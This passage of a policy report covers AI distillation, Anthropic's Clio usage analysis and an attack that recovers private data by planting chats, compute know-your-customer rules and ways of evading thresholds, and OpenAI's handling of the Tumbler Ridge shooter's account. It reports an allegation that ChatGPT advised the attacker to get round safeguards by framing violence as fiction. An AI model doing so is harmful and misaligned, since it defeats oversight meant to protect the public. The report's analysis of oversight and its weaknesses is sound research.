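The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads CSET, was more cautious in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but said public information did not show how much they gained. Distillation can supply training data and let a developer shorten or skip some stages, but it can't reproduce a whole model. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs stay close behind American ones, and considered other factors, including the Chinese labs' own innovation, at least as important.

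Toner testified in April, before Anthropic published its much larger counts for Alibaba. Those counts don't settle the question, because they indicate how hard a lab tried but don't show how much its model improved. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agents' use of tools from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it gives no figures. A better test would train the same open-weight model with and without a comparable set of Claude's answers and publish the difference. Until someone does this, Toner's caution seems more justified than the agencies' confidence.

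Some outsiders also question how clearly a provider can tell copying from ordinary use. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, told CNBC that "the boundary between legitimate use and adversarial exploitation is often blurry", according to TechInformed. That is true of prompts, since a university team building a test set may also send thousands of similar questions, but less so of false identities and stolen cards, which honest researchers don't need. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic might have gone public to strengthen the case against selling chips to China. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had itself settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and reported that online commentators had raised other complaints about its data collection.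 Anthropic's possible motive and its own record on data are reasons to want independent checks, but they aren't evidence that it identified the wrong companies.

One of the agencies' recommendations, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, would make mistakes matter more. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate customers. A legitimate customer who receives altered answers may build a product on them and never find out why it works badly, whereas one banned by mistake knows about the ban and can appeal.

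## Measuring ordinary use without reading individual chats

A provider that wants to stop hackers and distillers without punishing legitimate customers has to know what those customers normally do. Many chats are private, and users send millions of messages a day, so some companies use AI models to read the chats rather than having staff read a sample. Staff see only descriptions of large groups of chats.

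### How Clio turns chats into groups

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented system of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in the 2024 paper *Clio*. The system works in five steps.

1. A small, cheap Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
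2. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
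5. Clio arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down.

In one example from a public collection of chats, a user asks for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio puts the request in a group about social media captions, which belongs to a broader group about digital marketing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

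### How accurate and how private the results are

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic from a list of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Staff who checked real conversations found that about 3% of those in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

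These tests covered what people talked about, but not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the accuracy figures for such judgements.

Another Claude model rated how much private information remained at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final descriptions contained such details. The rating model rated about 98% of test examples correctly. This test measured accidental leaks, not deliberate attempts to cause them.

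Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked their own copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical chats with real public ones and acted as an outsider who could plant chats in the data. The outsider knew only a target's age, gender and one symptom, but recovered that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when confident. Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks.

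Anthropic had meanwhile given researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it was about to publish. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. The two results are compatible because the Imperial team worked from finished data and could not plant anything in it.

Anthropic considers planting chats possible but impractical, mainly because an outsider doesn't know when a study will take its sample or what questions it will cover. Random sampling also makes planting harder. If a study samples one conversation in 2,000 and drops groups smaller than 50, an attacker would have to plant about 100,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, and a target's single chat would still have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being included.

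Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors already send Claude huge numbers of messages, and that a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance might know how a study works. Anthropic's published analysis covers an outsider who plants chats and a dishonest researcher separately, but not the two working together. Sampling probably protects most people well in a broad study, but it would protect them much less in a study that took most of the chats on a narrow subject.

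Annamalai and colleagues want a formal guarantee, such as differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so the results barely depend on any one person. OpenAI uses differential privacy for its published usage statistics. It is harder to apply to Clio, which produces written descriptions as well as numbers.

### What a minimum group size hides

Suppose a provider analyses 100,000 conversations and drops every group with fewer than 50 accounts.

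| What the group asks about | Accounts | Does it appear in the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Diets for people with diabetes | 400 | Yes |
| Living with a very rare blood disorder | 3 | No |
| Breaking into a water company's control system | 1 | No |
| Advertising keywords, requested by one spammer's fake accounts | 300 | Yes |

The minimum group size protects the three patients, whose neighbours might recognise them from even a vague description, but it also hides the attacker. Lowering it to one would reveal both the patients and the attacker. The spammer shows up only because the scheme needs many accounts. Rare conversations can also disappear into a larger group, for example if Clio puts the patients' conversations with general medical questions.

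Dropping a small group from the results doesn't always hide it. In Anthropic's example, a study of 100 conversations reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% showed medium, so anyone can work out that the remaining conversation was rated high. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps to reveal something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both the minimum and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The patients' privacy then depends on who has access and what they do with it.

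### Finding coordinated abuse and bad classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of abuse that Clio helped find. In the first, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and found the accounts were working together. In the second, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In the third, accounts resold access to Claude. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone solely because of a Clio group, so staff reviewed each case first.

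Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's misuse classifiers. The team had a Claude model rate how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, then looked for groups where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, the kind of document that apparently led to a recruiter losing an OpenAI account. They also flagged discussions of monsters' fighting abilities in *Dungeons & Dragons*, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The ratings could be wrong too, but staff can use the disagreements to decide which conversations to check.

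### What ordinary users do

In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that personal matters made up about 35% of conversations in its chat and office-work products on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Claude most often produced explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) or guidance (11%). Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth.

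Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to samples of their use. Large majorities said AI made them faster, but only 12% of respondents were women and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, so the survey does not represent the general public well.

OpenAI publishes similar figures under the name Signals. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than a billion people used ChatGPT, and were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task. Requests involving images and other media reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April.

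According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the share of work messages on consumer accounts fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. This doesn't show that people used AI less for work, because they may have moved their work to business accounts or to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, neither of which Signals covers.

Routing services can compare models from many developers. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late 2025. Role-play made up about half of the tokens for open-weight models.

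| Source | Period | What it sampled | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | One week in October 2024 | 1 million Claude chats | Business, API and zero-data-retention customers |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Spring 2026, including the US tax deadline | A slice of conversations every day | Claude traffic through other companies' clouds |
| OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) | July 2024 to September 2026 | Messages from individual ChatGPT plans | Business accounts and Codex; declared under-18s; people who opted out of training |
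| OpenRouter | Mostly 2025 | Tokens passing through its service | Anyone who goes directly to a provider |

Programming looks much more important in the OpenRouter study than in the Economic Index, partly because developers are OpenRouter's main customers and partly because the study counts tokens. In Anthropic's data on work, a typical conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. If a service handled only these two kinds of conversation, in equal numbers, app building would account for half of its conversations but about 94% of its tokens.

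None of these studies covers people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

### Using the figures to judge misuse

The number of accounts a provider bans means little without the number of people doing similar things legitimately. Suppose a provider bans 100 accounts for dangerous biology requests in March and 200 in June. If the number of users with biology questions rose from 50,000 to 200,000 over the same period, the ban rate fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, even though the higher count looks like a growing threat.

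When calculating a ban rate, the provider must also use the same group of users in the numerator and the denominator. One analysis in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but it left out banned users. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of ordinary habits, but a ban rate would have to include them.

Clio's own groups are a poor basis for such rates. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups, and that the instructions for naming them favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal help may end up under "uncredentialed legal advice". The company recommends counting with fixed categories, then using Clio's groups to understand what each category contains.

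Usage studies also help a provider predict whom a new restriction would hurt. Researchers at Stanford found that in more than half of the Claude conversations they studied, people handed over tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Blocking legal questions to stop a few fraudsters would therefore affect many people when the answer matters.

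Knowing the normal pattern can also prevent false alarms. On 14 April 2026, tax questions in the United States were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A detector that treated any sudden surge of similar requests as coordinated abuse would have wrongly flagged many people asking about their taxes.

### Proposals for regular public reports

Companies now decide what to publish about use. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed regular reports like those of social media companies, with standard contents set by outsiders. They based the contents on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and use after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index had changed its questions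 and added companies, so the fall may overstate how much individual developers' openness declined.

A useful quarterly report would give the number of active accounts and, for each topic, the share of conversations and how often the provider blocked requests or banned users. It would also list the customers it left out. Routing services, large apps and companies that host open-weight models would need to report as well, because developers can't see much of the use that goes through them.

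The reports would need common categories. Anthropic divides conversations into work, personal use and coursework, while OpenAI divides messages into asking, doing and expressing, so a reader can't compare the two. Both companies already match some work to US government lists of jobs or work activities, which would be a good starting point.

Sample sizes need clear definitions too. OpenAI says its 2025 study with the Harvard economist David Deming drew on 1.5 million conversations, but the HBS AI Institute at Harvard describes a sample of about 1.1 million.

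Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop argued in 2024 that governments should help combine data on how people use models and applications with data on incidents and wider effects. For example, a provider may see that thousands of people ask about their medication, but only a health service could find out whether any of them were harmed.

### Outside access and companies' objections

Outside researchers can download OpenAI's Signals data and reuse it freely, but OpenAI chose the categories. Anthropic went further in a 2026 pilot, described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), by letting groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR ask their own questions. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations on consumer plans but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, safety, confidential information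 and accuracy, but couldn't block publication of findings merely because they were embarrassing.

The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, which is one objection to doing this regularly. Anthropic staff checked every group description before sharing it. Simple counts in fixed categories would need much less checking, so a company could publish those every quarter and run custom studies only for questions it can't answer with counts.

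Companies also worry about competitors. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing Claude's most common uses could hurt Anthropic commercially. Reporting percentages instead of totals, after a delay of a few months, would reduce that risk. Applying the same rule to every large provider would prevent any company from losing out by going first.

Reports could also teach misusers what works. In the pilot, Anthropic withheld or edited descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, but shared most of what the studies found about the misuse itself. These changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic told the researchers which groups it had changed and why. Public reports could follow the same practice.

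Making sure the categories are right is harder. The pilot's researchers tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic discarded one set of Oxford's results because it suspected a badly worded question had distorted them. The researchers couldn't check for such errors themselves because they couldn't read the conversations. An outside auditor could check a few hundred classifications inside the company's systems, using chats from users who had agreed to this.

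## Customer checks at cloud providers: seeing who builds models

Misuse detection and usage studies begin once a model has users. To learn about a powerful model before then, a government has to find out who is training it. A compute provider will notice an order for thousands of chips, even if it doesn't know who the real customer is.

### The 2023 proposal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require identity checks on the largest buyers of computing power, partly to address a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

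Their scheme would work roughly as follows.

1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of operations (single calculations such as a multiplication) that a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the strongest models.
2. The compute provider tracks each customer's total, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access.
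3. The provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, including anyone who holds at least 25% of it, and compares the answers with government registers. It also asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
4. The provider keeps records of whom it served or refused, and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
5. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs include strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding and a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.
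6. The government can order the provider to pause or stop service, and can fine providers that ignore the rules.

Egan and Heim expected customer checks to cost little because few customers would reach the threshold. An estimate they cite put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, and a customer spending that much usually negotiates with a sales team anyway. But they warned that rules without penalties achieve little. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

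The question about purpose is the hardest part to enforce. A customer can say it is simulating the weather, and the provider normally can't look at the code or data to check.

### Telling training from serving

The provider can still learn a good deal from records it keeps for other reasons. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what compute providers' data could show. Billing records include the type and number of chips and the hours of use, all of which are hard for a customer to falsify. Providers also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep their data centres running, and some measure how busy each chip is.

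In 2024 a large training run would probably have used tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data with one another in regular patterns but sending little to the outside world. A company serving a chatbot, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users, and its load rises and falls with their working day. In six interviews, commercial compute providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect measurements of load and data traffic to improve their services.

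The evidence that software can sort these patterns reliably is encouraging but indirect. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, but that is a different task from separating training from serving. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifiers. If a provider checked 200 large customers with a 5% error rate, it would misjudge about ten of them. That would be tolerable if the provider asked those customers for an explanation, but not if it reported them straight to the government.

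Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing and that the provider check the declaration against the measurements. A customer could disguise a training run by using the chips in an unusual way, but this would make the run slower, which may be too expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

The typical pattern of training has probably changed since 2024. Developers now put more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating answers looks more like serving a model to users than older kinds of training did, so a provider would need to keep updating its classifier.

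### Estimating the total computation

A provider can estimate a customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each, the share of that speed actually achieved (the utilisation) and the running time. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

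The provider knows three of these numbers from its bills but may have to guess the utilisation. If it assumes 30%, it will estimate the total after 290 days at 7.5 × 10^25 and conclude that the customer is well below the threshold. Counters built into the chips can give a better estimate of utilisation. Power readings help too, though power use doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done.

Small differences in how compute is calculated can change the result. Heim and colleagues write that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100's speed, about 38,000 would be enough over the same period and at the same utilisation. A regulator would need to prescribe the formula, or two providers could report the same customer differently.

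The total also doesn't show what the customer did. A company that used the 10,000 chips to answer users' questions would reach 10^26 operations just as fast without training anything. The total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any training run, and the provider needs the patterns of use to make a closer estimate.

### Splitting the job between providers

If a threshold applies to each provider separately, a developer can stay under it by using several providers. For example, it could split the 10^26 run equally among five, either using them one after another and moving the partly trained model each time, or renting 2,000 chips from each at once.

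| | Chips at each provider | Time at each | Operations each provider counts | Time to reach 10^26 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10,000 | 290 days | 10^26 | 290 days |
| Five, one after another | 10,000 | 58 days | 2 × 10^25 | 290 days |
| Five at once | 2,000 | 290 days | 2 × 10^25 | About 4 years |

Both ways of splitting keep every provider at 20% of the threshold, too low to trigger even the first warning. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also look at each customer's rate of computing. This would expose a developer that moves from one provider to the next, because each provider would see a customer with enough chips to cross the threshold within a year. It would probably miss a developer that uses five providers at once. But that developer has a practical problem, because its five groups of chips must keep exchanging results over slower outside connections.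 Providers measure this traffic and sometimes bill for it.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run across providers becomes impractical as models grow. If the next generation needs ten times the threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. That is a good argument for a run of 10^27 operations, but a developer that wants to go slightly over 10^26 needs only two providers, and would have to hide its identity from fewer companies.

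Providers could catch more of this splitting by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the others. But if a developer used a different shell company at each provider, the method would find a match only if the providers had traced each shell to its beneficial owner.

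Even a threshold that nobody evades goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want governments to be able to halt large training runs altogether. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given level on broad tests with less computing than its predecessors. This would keep the rule aimed at capable models, but each reduction would cover more customers, including many ordinary ones.

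### The US rule proposed in 2024

The US government came closest to adopting such a scheme when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule rested on two executive orders. Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers. Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for the companies to also report foreign customers who train large AI models.

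Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The rule therefore covered foreign customers but not American developers. Under Biden's order, American developers had to report their own large training runs, but Heim and colleagues pointed out that nobody had a clear way to check those reports.

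The proposed rule, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policies as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would require US cloud companies to identify foreign customers before opening accounts for them. A company would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and phone number, and the names of any beneficial owners. It would also record the network addresses from which the customer used the account, keep all these records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its procedures to the Commerce Department every year. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to make similar checks. If a reseller failed to fix known problems, the cloud company would have to drop it within 30 days.

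If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The Commerce Department would define the technical conditions separately and could update them. A provider with an approved anti-abuse programme could get an exemption from the identity checks but would still have to report training runs.

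This covered many more customers than Egan and Heim had proposed. It applied to every foreign account, including free trials, so a student in Brazil renting one small server would have faced the same basic questions as a company renting 10,000 chips. It would have affected Americans too, because a provider can't know that a customer is American without asking.

The department could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts from a country or person linked to malicious cyber activity. That power depended on past misuse and, as Heim and colleagues noted, gave the government no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

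### Objections, and what became of the rule

Much of the industry's case against identity checks predates the AI provisions. In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security received 21 comments on an early notice about Trump's order. Many commenters supported keeping more records, but most worried about the cost. Some said that capable hackers would get around any identity check, and others said that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies if the US government could cut them off. The law firm Baker Botts expected a significant impact on cloud companies and their foreign resellers in its summary of the 2024 proposal, *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*.

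The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that customer checks at cloud companies conflicted with other rules, such as those on privacy. European law is an obvious source of conflict, since the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The legal basis for the checks also raises a civil-liberties problem. A rule that rests on emergency powers lasts only as long as the emergency, so the government would have to keep declaring one, and Heim and colleagues expected critics to call this overreach.

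These objections, including those about cost and privacy, are much stronger against the government's proposed checks on every foreign account than against its proposed reports on large training runs. Only a handful of companies rent enough chips for a 10^26 run, and they can afford the paperwork.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind both the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. The identity checks, the more burdensome half of the rule, rest on Trump's own earlier order, which the revocation didn't affect. In May 2026, two years after the deadline for comments, AGORA still listed the whole rule as proposed and not enacted, although the text it held dated from March 2025. The proposal appears to have stalled, in which case it never required cloud companies to tell the government about a foreign customer's training run.

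### Banning remote access

Some lawmakers preferred a ban. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2023 would have prohibited helping anyone in China or Macau use export-controlled chips remotely or through the cloud. It did not become law.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because a cloud provider can limit a customer's computing or cut it off at any time, whereas a company that buys a chip can keep it and use it for anything. A ban would also push Chinese developers towards other countries' clouds or their own chips, where the United States could not see what they were doing. Egan and Heim instead wanted to require a licence to sell large amounts of computing to organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign entities that face trade restrictions.

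Even a ban would need customer checks, because a cloud company can't refuse Chinese developers if it doesn't know which customers they own. MiniMax's shell company shows how easily a developer can hide its ownership. A location check would not be enough, since a Chinese company can send its requests through a server in Singapore.

The chip controls have since loosened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications to export certain chips to China, which the government had previously presumed it would refuse. A Chinese developer that gets a licence can put the chips in its own data centre, and American cloud companies then have no records of what it does with them.

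### Developers with their own data centres

Customer checks also miss American developers that own their chips, such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres. Other leading developers rent from companies that have invested in them, as OpenAI has from Microsoft and Anthropic has from Amazon. Heim and colleagues warned that a developer and a provider that both profit from fast progress have a reason to file false reports together. They suggested government inspections, whistleblower schemes and a register of who buys advanced chips.

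Biden's order required companies to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, the equivalent of 100,000 of the chips in the example. The 10,000-chip cluster would have been below this threshold even though it could complete a 10^26-operation training run in ten months.

The gap matters less because governments already know that Google and OpenAI train frontier models. Customer checks are most useful for finding unexpected builders, such as an unknown company that suddenly rents 10,000 chips. Egan and Heim's proposal is still a good one for that purpose, but it was never a reliable way to find out what the largest developers are doing.

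### When the computing happens after training

A bigger change since 2023 is that developers and users can get better results from a finished model by using more computing power each time they run it. The model may reason for longer, or try a problem many times and combine the results. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a small Qwen model that in this way matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

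To illustrate how this could affect a training threshold, Ansari describes an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training but might need only 10^24 if the developer uses extra computing when the model runs. The 10,000 chips could do that much training in about three days. These are not measured figures, and extra computing can't make up for every weakness in a model. Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still limits what users can achieve, but argue that more people will be able to reach dangerous abilities as weaker models improve.

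Both papers cover checks at this later stage. Ansari mostly asks whether the technology for a check exists, and counts the check as ready if a major provider already sells or uses that technology. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also ask whether cloud companies could run the checks legally and profitably.

| Check | What it could show | How feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens, including those used for reasoning | Which accounts use unusually large amounts of computing | Ready, according to Ansari |
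| Identifying the customer | Who is responsible for the account | Account records are ready, according to Ansari; full checks may conflict with privacy law, according to Goemans and colleagues |
| Looking for unusual patterns of computing | Possible large-scale searches for software flaws | Possible in principle, but misuse may not stand out, according to Goemans and colleagues |
| Scanning content automatically | Signs of particular kinds of misuse | Doubtful at the necessary scale for legal and commercial reasons, according to Goemans and colleagues |
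| Logging which parts of a model each request activates | The general kind of work | Two to three years away, according to Ansari |
| Running the model in protected hardware that certifies what ran | Whether the provider ran the model it claims | Two to three years away, according to Ansari |
| Measuring the energy each request uses | The amount of computing | Speculative, according to Ansari |

Ansari's ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person independently rated seven of the twenty checks and gave five of them the same rating. "Ready" is also a low standard. A provider that counts tokens for billing has data it can use for monitoring, but it can't tell from the count whether a customer who used a billion tokens was attacking software or defending it.

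For this reason, Goemans and colleagues suggest combining checks. If a classifier flags possible work on a dangerous pathogen and the same account's computing use suddenly jumps, the provider would have grounds to inspect selected logs, unless the activity fits what it knows about a verified customer. This seems more sensible than acting on either signal alone. The combined approach still requires stored content, and Goemans and colleagues say nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud companies could do it.

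The combination works best when the cloud company hosts the model. If a customer rents bare chips and runs a downloaded model, the provider sees no token counts or flagged requests. Goemans and colleagues think content checks on such customers might need advances in confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep a customer's data secret while proving selected facts about it.

Egan and Heim's simpler check, a verified name and a count of chips, would still work for such a customer, but not at a threshold meant for training. A group running attacks around the clock on 500 of the example's rented chips would take almost 16 years to reach 10^26 operations. Catching it within a month would require a threshold of about 5 × 10^23 operations, which would also catch every ordinary business that kept 500 chips equally busy.

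## Reporting to authorities and sharing warnings between companies

When a company finds something alarming in its records, banning the account protects only its own service. Whether anyone else learns of the danger depends on whether the company has found a person who seems likely to hurt someone, an organised operation such as an espionage campaign, or a dangerous event involving the model itself, such as the theft of its parameters. Most AI laws that require reports cover only the last of these.

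### Who reports what, and to whom

| | A person who may harm someone | A malicious operation | A dangerous event involving a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider, after human review | The provider's investigators | The model's developer |
| To whom | Police | Victims, other companies, security agencies | A government agency named in the law |
| Level of suspicion | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own | The law defines it, usually as serious harm that has already happened |
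| How fast | Usually no deadline | Usually no deadline | From 24 hours to 15 days |
| Protection for whoever reports | Privacy laws allow disclosure in emergencies | Some legal cover for sharing technical data about attacks | Confidential handling; protection for whistleblowers in California |
| Protection for the person reported | Little before the police arrive | Appeal against the ban | Reports need not name a user |

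OpenAI notifies the police if its reviewers find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" in a flagged conversation. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*.

The law mostly permits these reports without requiring them. The US Stored Communications Act lets online services give the authorities a user's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Canada's federal privacy law allows similar disclosures, but the company must then tell the person whose information it shared. However, both countries require online services to report child sexual abuse material.

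Companies also decide for themselves whom to warn about a malicious operation. During the ten days Anthropic spent mapping GTG-1002's espionage campaign, it warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. A company under attack can use such a warning without knowing who the attacker is. But police who are warned about a person need that person's name, address and what they wrote, so a mistaken report does much more damage.

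### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school and took her own life, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen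 employees had debated whether to alert the authorities.

*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) heard from OpenAI only after the attack. The provincial government says OpenAI did not mention the account when it met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a previously scheduled meeting. According to SeekYourSounds, the company asked for a police contact the day after that meeting. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed.

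The parties disagree about who decided not to call the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in September, alleging that the company's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that its leaders refused. Weichel (2026) noted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested this allegation. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that the cases should be heard in British Columbia.

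Outsiders cannot judge the reviewers' decision without the conversations, and OpenAI refused to give them to the province. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The provincial privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and in October the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

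According to the lawsuit, one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but the public record doesn't contain enough to tell. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had visited the home several times because of concerns about the attacker's mental health. The chats might have persuaded them to act, or officers might have just added them to a file. The attacker's second account is a clearer failure, because OpenAI had decided she should not use ChatGPT and she kept using it.

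### What OpenAI and Canada did next

According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals in the preceding months. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under these rules, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. That judgement came in February 2026, when OpenAI knew what the user had gone on to do, so it is weak evidence of how the rules would work on an unfamiliar account.

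OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. It said its work with Canada would cover transparency about its reports to police. Its April description of the reporting process doesn't include the number of reports.

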